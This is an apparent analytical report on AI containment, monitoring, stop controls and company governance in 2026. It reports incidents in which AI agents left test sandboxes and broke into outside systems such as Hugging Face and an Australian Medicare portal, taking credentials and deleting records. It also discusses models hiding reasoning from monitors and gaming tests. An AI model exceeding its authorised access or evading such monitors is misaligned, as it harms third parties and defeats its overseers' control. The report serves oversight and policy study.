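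In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If a set of agents uses 1,000 hours of chip time, monitoring them takes about another 200. The percentage is relative to the monitored inference, not the company's whole computing budget, and OpenAI says it varies a lot with the kind of work. This is still a substantial amount of compute, and a company in a hurry would have a reason to reduce it.

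Checking actions one at a time may not be enough, because a series of harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. After problems with an earlier long-running model, OpenAI wrote that monitoring must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" It then began to monitor whole sequences.

Monitoring also relies heavily on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. That reasoning is only useful if it is honest. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally included the chain of thought. When it added a new classifier to its training environments, it modified the design to avoid teaching the model to evade the classifier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,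 a set of guidelines from 28 September, deals with the same danger. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders that score a model would not see its reasoning, and companies would store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

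In August, Anthropic built a classifier that watches evaluations in real time for attempts to leave the testing environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than reviewing records afterwards, but the classifier has less information than an investigator who can read the whole history, so the two methods are best used together. In the same month, Anthropic expanded its slower monitoring to cover most other internal use of agents. Before the incidents, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

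### From the alert to the shutdown

Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that they "are required" to pause, which is a little stronger than OpenAI's own wording.

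The rule rightly requires a pause when there is doubt, but it still depends on the judgement of tired or busy people. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers could make the same mistake with any alert, including one about an escape.

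Stopping the model is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include being unable to shut a model down. In November the company introduced a central stop control for research, which it describes in *Control Room*. Each research job gets an identity number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A person or a monitor can stop the job by withdrawing that permission. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI put the control in this software because researchers' own code varies too much and changes too often to hold it safely.

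A model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order. This delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI hopes to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, the models get no permission and produce nothing. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, says that this failure mode already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days.

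Suppose that OpenAI's monitoring surfaces a suspicious action at 14:00, that the alert gets the highest priority, and that everyone takes as long as the rules allow:

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 14:00:00 | Monitoring surfaces the activity |
| 14:30:00 | The alert reaches staff |
| 15:00:00 | Staff have not ruled out a false alarm, so they order a stop |
| 15:00:35 | The model can produce no more output for that job |

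The stop control takes up about 1 percent of that hour. Making it instant would help very little compared with speeding up the alert or the decision.

Timing may also start some time after the model acts. OpenAI checks its main training runs at the end of each turn of work, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. It is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If a model acted just after one of those checks, the total time could reach 90 minutes and 35 seconds.

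In practice OpenAI has responded faster than this. When a model in training reached the internet in September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors running, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before Hugging Face's systems were breached. Even the slowest permitted response would have been in time. There might not be enough time with a faster model, or with one that could do damage in a single step.

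OpenAI now responds to the clearest violations without waiting for a human decision. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's November account, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. If detection took as long as it did in September and the stop took the full 35 seconds, the model would lose the ability to act in just under 16 minutes.

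A stop order can't undo what a model has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the research job may keep running without further output from the model. Control Room also works only on jobs that pass through it. OpenAI says it checks constantly for models running outside the system, but it couldn't stop a copy of the weights from being run on somebody else's computers.

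### Why OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages

OpenAI's overview *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Four layers of protection apply at all three stages: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The last three are barriers. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developer intends, which reduces how often those barriers are needed.

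During research, OpenAI relies most on the sandbox. A model at this stage may not have finished its safety training, so the company has little reason to trust it. The model also does not need live internet access, and OpenAI has trained its frontier models without it since the autumn.

Internal deployment changes this, because staff now use the model for real work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the same overview, reports that staff can give the model wider access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. Without any of this access, the model would be safer but nearly useless to engineers. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment, safeguards in the surrounding system, and real-time monitoring. These should prevent the model from getting round restrictions or sending confidential data to places it has no permission to use.

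In external deployment the users are strangers, and some of them will try to misuse the model. Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers, therefore matter more here, and they need constant testing. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the best human entries in a competition to defeat its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the human competition had taken weeks or months. Such a system helps a company test its own defences, but it would also help an attacker who built something similar.

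OpenAI also has less control over where a released model works. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex runs commands on the customer's own computer, within limits the customer can change. By default, those commands can't use the network and can change files only in the current project. They can read files well outside the project, because ordinary programming tools need files from all over the machine. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible within these limits, and relies on alignment to make them less likely.

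As a model becomes more useful, OpenAI relies less on the sandbox and more on alignment. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI called the detection and containment of harmful actions "a second layer of defense", behind a very high standard of alignment. This shift is hard to avoid if anyone is going to use the model for real work, but it leaves the company depending on the layer that is hardest to measure. An engineer can inspect a sandbox's settings, while OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that the company cannot put a model into every situation it might meet and that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

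Models can also recognise that they are being tested and act differently. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would fear. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests have some predictive value. But OpenAI says that evidence from one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

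The layers can also interfere with each other. When a safeguard blocks an action, the company doesn't find out what the model would have done without it. Blocking therefore makes the model safer to use but its alignment harder to judge.

### Rules for outside testers

Outside testers often need a model with its safeguards reduced, because otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards rather than the model's abilities. The tests themselves add to the risk. Anthropic observes that cybersecurity evaluations reward persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that testers run them thousands of times. In Anthropic's July incidents, Claude models running in a testing company's environment gained access to real computer systems.

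In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the tests begin, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, with no internet and ideally inside a second sandbox.
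- Testers confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the permitted area.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as descriptions of the setting, which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor that has been given those limits watches the model's reasoning, actions and network use, and ends the exercise if the model exceeds them.

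Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself. Some evaluations need internet access, and for those Anthropic works with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far.

The rules depend on testers following them, and Anthropic's main power over a tester is to withhold the next model. The rules also left out a larger group, the approved partners who were already using Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as running without cybersecurity safeguards. At the end of August, the company was still developing rules for those partners.

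Anthropic gave no response time comparable to OpenAI's 30 minutes, and did not estimate how much computing power its monitoring uses. It did say that in a security drive that began in April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Most of this happened before the July incidents. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations during the drive, especially those run by third parties.

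### Other developers, and what outsiders have checked

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less about how their protocols work day to day. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first defence against a model that deceives its developer, but acknowledged that this would no longer be enough once models could reason in ways people can't follow. Meta's framework from the same year limits access to models at the highest risk level to a small number of experts and halts their development. xAI's framework focuses on filters against misuse. None of these documents sets a deadline for responding to an alert or states what monitoring costs. Meta has a particular reason to publish more, because SecurityWeek reports that it disclosed an incident similar to Anthropic's, involving the same testing company.

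Outsiders have checked very little of what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their new measures. Press reports on the 30-minute rule, the monitoring system and Control Room mostly repeat the companies' own posts, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Diario TI found no published independent validation of OpenAI's replay of the July incident. CIOL noted that OpenAI had released no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it had stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without the false-alarm figure, it is hard to know whether staff will still take the alerts seriously after a few months.

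Some outside checks are planned. Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will assess whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and whether the existing safeguards would detect this.

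## Who inside a company decides to restrict, pause or release a model?

Under the safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic, staff test a model and report the results, senior executives decide how to respond, and a board can review the decision. But the executives choose some of the people who review their decisions, and they have a large say in rewriting the frameworks.

### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

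OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, so OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI needs adequate safeguards during development.

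The latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be the one from April 2025. Under it, staff send one report on their test results and another on the planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior OpenAI staff appointed by the company's leadership. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates can accept or reject the recommendation.

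The rating of Astra for cybersecurity is the best-documented example. OpenAI calls a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on a benchmark of known flaws, and it got a perfect score. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

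OpenAI still had to use judgement in rating the model. The first condition requires attacks on "many" critical systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI cautiously chose the higher rating, but another company could rate the model High on the same results.

In late July, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which specialised in these assessments, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). Other teams took over its work on biological and cybersecurity risks, and the framework stayed in force. This may put the assessors closer to the engineers who build safeguards, but no single team now works only on the most severe risks.

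### The committee that can overrule management

The Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's management. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and that board appoints the committee's members.

The committee's clearest powers come from a deal with two state governments. OpenAI began as a charity, so when it reorganised its commercial arm in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop it. They let it proceed on conditions, which Delaware's attorney general set out in a statement that month:

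- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can observe meetings of the company's board but cannot be a member of it.

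On paper, the committee comes close to being a forum in Bovens's sense. Both states elect their attorney general, so officials who answer to voters have shaped who inside OpenAI can say no. The conditions don't give those officials a vote on any particular model.

Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever used its veto. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential.

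The committee is also less separate from the company than it sounds. When the reorganisation took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the company's board.

In the best-known case of an OpenAI board overruling management, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't uphold its decision when employees and major investors opposed it.

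### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

The first pause of 2026 came after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying the work would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

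Astra was not involved in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It therefore paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also added an alignment test that Astra had to pass before the company extended the model's internal use.

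On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same post, judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It supported this judgement by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into prohibited cybersecurity work, while Sol refused 59 percent. In tests modelled on the July incident, Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, while Sol without its usual safeguards did so 56 percent of the time.

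These are large improvements, but the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. The rollout began two days later, with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work. Outsiders had known since August that the rating was possible, but they learned that OpenAI had confirmed it only when they also learned that the company considered the model safe to release.

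The second training pause came in late September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the new flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October. By then two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses from a separate review. They said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

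The pause was still in effect when news came that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI cited Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

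Only the two announcements about Astra's rating followed the framework's path from a capability test to a threshold to stronger safeguards. Incidents led to both training pauses, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The framework has no capability threshold for whether a model stays within its limits. OpenAI seems to have recognised this gap, since it wrote on 18 August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

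We also don't know who made these decisions. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. In November it wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The committee may have approved every decision or learned of some only afterwards.

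The pauses are still good evidence that OpenAI's management will stop expensive work when it believes the risk is too high. Both ended when OpenAI decided its own repairs were adequate.

### Safety cases before training continues

Under a threshold system, work normally continues until a test gives a reason to stop. With a safety case, the developer must argue that the next step is safe before taking it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to make such a case for developing a system as well as for deploying it.

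On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the work, and incident investigations.

Suppose that a company wants to continue a training run for two more weeks. Its main claim might be that the model won't cause serious harm outside the company in that time. Three smaller claims could support it:

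1. The model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The evidence would come from alignment tests.
2. If it does, the sandbox will hold. The evidence would come from exercises in which earlier versions of the model attacked it.
3. If the sandbox fails, monitoring will catch the model in time. The evidence would come from replays of past incidents and from measured response times.

Reviewers would then look for ways each claim could be wrong. For the first claim, The Indian Express reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set specific levels of recognition that block further progress.

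Reviewers must also ask whether the claims could fail together. If each of the three fails one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail once in 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a single fault can defeat all of them, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. A capable model that has escape as a goal might cause this by behaving well in the alignment tests and holding back when asked to attack the sandbox.

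OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. In November it said it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

OpenAI's reviews would take place inside the company, under the executives who want the training run to continue, whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission. Writing out the argument should still help, because it makes staff state their assumptions and gives the board, or a future regulator, something specific to challenge.

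### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, this policy is voluntary, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets legal requirements. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, which mainly covers models it has released and only in some cases applies to internal use.

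Under version 2.2 of the policy, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions after reviewing the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. If they decided to go ahead, they shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer's approval was necessary, so in principle the officer could block a model. Sam McCandlish, who held the post first, and Jared Kaplan, who took over in October 2024, are both co-founders of Anthropic. They know the technology very well, but neither is independent of management.

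Since February, the policy has centred on Risk Reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes an assessment of the risks from its models and explains whether it should continue developing and deploying them. The board and the Trust receive each report, and outside parties can review it. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously.

The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They can elect some of the company's directors and, over time, a majority. They do not approve individual models. To stop a release, they would have to rely on the directors to overrule or replace Amodei.

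Anthropic says the Trust helps protect its mission from short-term commercial pressure. In October the company filed an S-1, the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public, and the filing makes the Trust look weaker. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely through a special share called Class F. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the Trust, which would take control only once enough of them had left. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. On his reading, it can protect the founders from impatient investors but can do little to restrain the founders themselves.

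| Body | Who appoints it | Can it overrule management? | Has it done so over a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | No, it recommends | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes, it can halt a release | Not public |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Could withhold approval under version 2.2 | No known case |
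| Anthropic's board | The Trust elects some directors | Yes | No known case |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own members | Only through the directors it elects | No known case |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of the other three American developers has a nonprofit or a trust above it. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold a majority of the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

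When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response under the company's framework, as quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025). The framework gives three councils as examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, and lets the company choose among them.

Meta has a firmer rule. It will halt development at the critical risk level, but only if it cannot reduce the risk. Meta also sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offered an attacker the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet the threshold.

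In December 2025 METR compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that nine, including xAI's, set conditions for halting deployment. Eight set conditions for halting development, but xAI's did not. Even xAI's deployment conditions may have little effect in practice, given the gap the Future of Life Institute found in the company's procedures.

### Changing the rules

METR counted Anthropic among the eight based on version 2.2, which the company replaced two months later. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

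Anthropic argued that a developer that paused alone would leave the field to less careful rivals. This is a serious argument, because one company's pause does not stop the others. But in a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the commitment is weakest when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

Anthropic could make the change without outside approval. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

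Six weeks after version 3.0 took effect without the pledge, Anthropic still kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. But that decision covered only one model, and if Anthropic decided differently about the next, customers and legislators could no longer cite the old promise.

The new policy also relies on public goals, which are easier to adjust. In May, Anthropic moved the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more immediate security work. That seems reasonable, and anyone can see the delay in the log Anthropic keeps of changes to its safety roadmap. Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" weakening goals because it can't meet them.

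OpenAI has revised its framework in a similar way. In April 2025 it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these limits, both OpenAI and Anthropic now have safety rules that may loosen in response to a competitor.

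*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praised the framework for covering misaligned models used inside the company. But it criticized the sections on safeguards for setting no required level of assurance, and concluded that the document "isn’t much of a commitment". The release of Astra supports this criticism, since the published rules contained no figure that outsiders could compare with Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate.

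After the summer's incidents, OpenAI set out to revise the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the existing text dates from 2023, so there is good reason to update it. As of mid-November, OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement. In the meantime, it has described stricter rules on monitoring, isolation and safety cases in a series of posts, but it can change these rules without issuing a new version of the framework.

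### Duties to shareholders and the public

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of such corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary company may find it hard to justify giving up a lot of profit for the public's sake.

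Public benefit corporation status gives directors room to delay a model, but it rarely forces them to. A court will accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and at a listed company they need to hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a release has no claim under this rule. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

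OpenAI has a stricter duty because of conditions it accepted from the attorneys general. On safety questions, its directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests rather than balance them against the mission. Anthropic was never a charity, so it did not have to accept similar conditions.

Anthropic will soon have many more shareholders. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports expectations that its share sale could raise about $100 billion and value the company at up to $2 trillion. The columnist objects that public shareholders will have no say in how Anthropic is run. They therefore couldn't vote to speed up a release, or to slow one down if they were worried about it. They could still sell their shares, and a falling price would put pressure on the founders.

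Anthropic tells investors that it may not be able to check its own models properly. It uses its models to help build their successors, and it warns that flaws could pass from one generation to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. New models could also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

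Mowshowitz's reading of the filing suggests that Anthropic doesn't intend to wait alone if it can't evaluate a model in time. He says the company will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models take over the work of improving themselves. The filing's warnings may help Anthropic defend itself against investors who later claim it hid the risk, but they don't oblige it to hold back a model it hasn't finished checking.

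## How well has containment worked?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems without permission. Most of the known cases happened during tests, when the companies had switched off some safeguards to measure what a model could do. Developers took anywhere from 15 minutes to more than six months to notice.

The dates below come mostly from the developers themselves, except where Hugging Face or the Australian government published its own.

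| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Who noticed first | When the developer told those affected | When the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (linked to Hugging Face on 20 July) | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic | 27 July, though it had not reached one of them by 30 July | 30 July |
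| Anthropic: a fourth breach | January | August | Anthropic | By September | September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 11 August (12 August in Australia) | OpenAI | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring | Unclear | By 26 September |

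The agents' activity on US government websites is the hardest case to judge. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had "probed" the sites over the summer, which could mean anything from repeated requests to an attempted break-in. The AP linked OpenAI's second training pause to this activity. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's incident report attributed the pause to the escape of 20 September instead.

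### What the models reached

Hugging Face suffered the most serious known breach. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger research model that it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the models were looking for the answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that much of this took less than 13 hours and that the models also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that the models had used four accounts on other services.

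Anthropic's first three breaches each involved a different model. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published software online that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model got into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In a longer assessment, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records, which the company had not mentioned in July.

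In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it read non-public files and wrote a small test file. The portal holds aggregate figures, not patients' histories, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The Australian government warned that the agent might also have affected three other official systems, but did not confirm it.

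The 20 September incident was much smaller. A research model in training, which should have had no access to the live internet, exchanged questions and answers with a public chatbot.

### How long the companies took to notice

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company announced the breach on 16 July and said it had gone to law enforcement, although it did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led OpenAI to trace the breach to its own agents came on 19 July, eight days after the breach began and six days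 after it ended.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to contain its agents. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to a serious compromise of an internal system. They took the system offline and made repairs. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

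The first of these warnings came about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and the June alert came two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. It says leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp at the time how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another.

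Anthropic began looking for breaches only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs and had identified three breaches by the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The speed of the discovery suggests that the evidence was easy to find. The runs involved each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to intervene.

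In August, while gathering records for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. They included a fourth breach, in January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no other cases that were as serious.

The affected organisations rarely detected the breaches themselves. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the activity, and neither had the Australian government. Of the incidents in the table with a known discoverer, only the one at Hugging Face was discovered by the victim. If a developer does not search its own records, such a breach may never be discovered.

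### How long they took to tell anyone

The Medicare case has the best-documented timeline, thanks to emails that the Australian government released in November. The notice came 83 days after the access when both are dated in Australian time, as in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates usually given, 18 June for the access and 10 September for the notice, are 84 days apart because the first is in American time and the second in Australian time.

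On that clock, the public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened:

| Period | Days |
| --- | --- |
| From the access (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government (10 September) | 29 |
| From the email to the public announcement (24 September) | 14 |

OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because the company had found the incident in a review covering billions of runs, but it could have given a provisional warning and corrected it later. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

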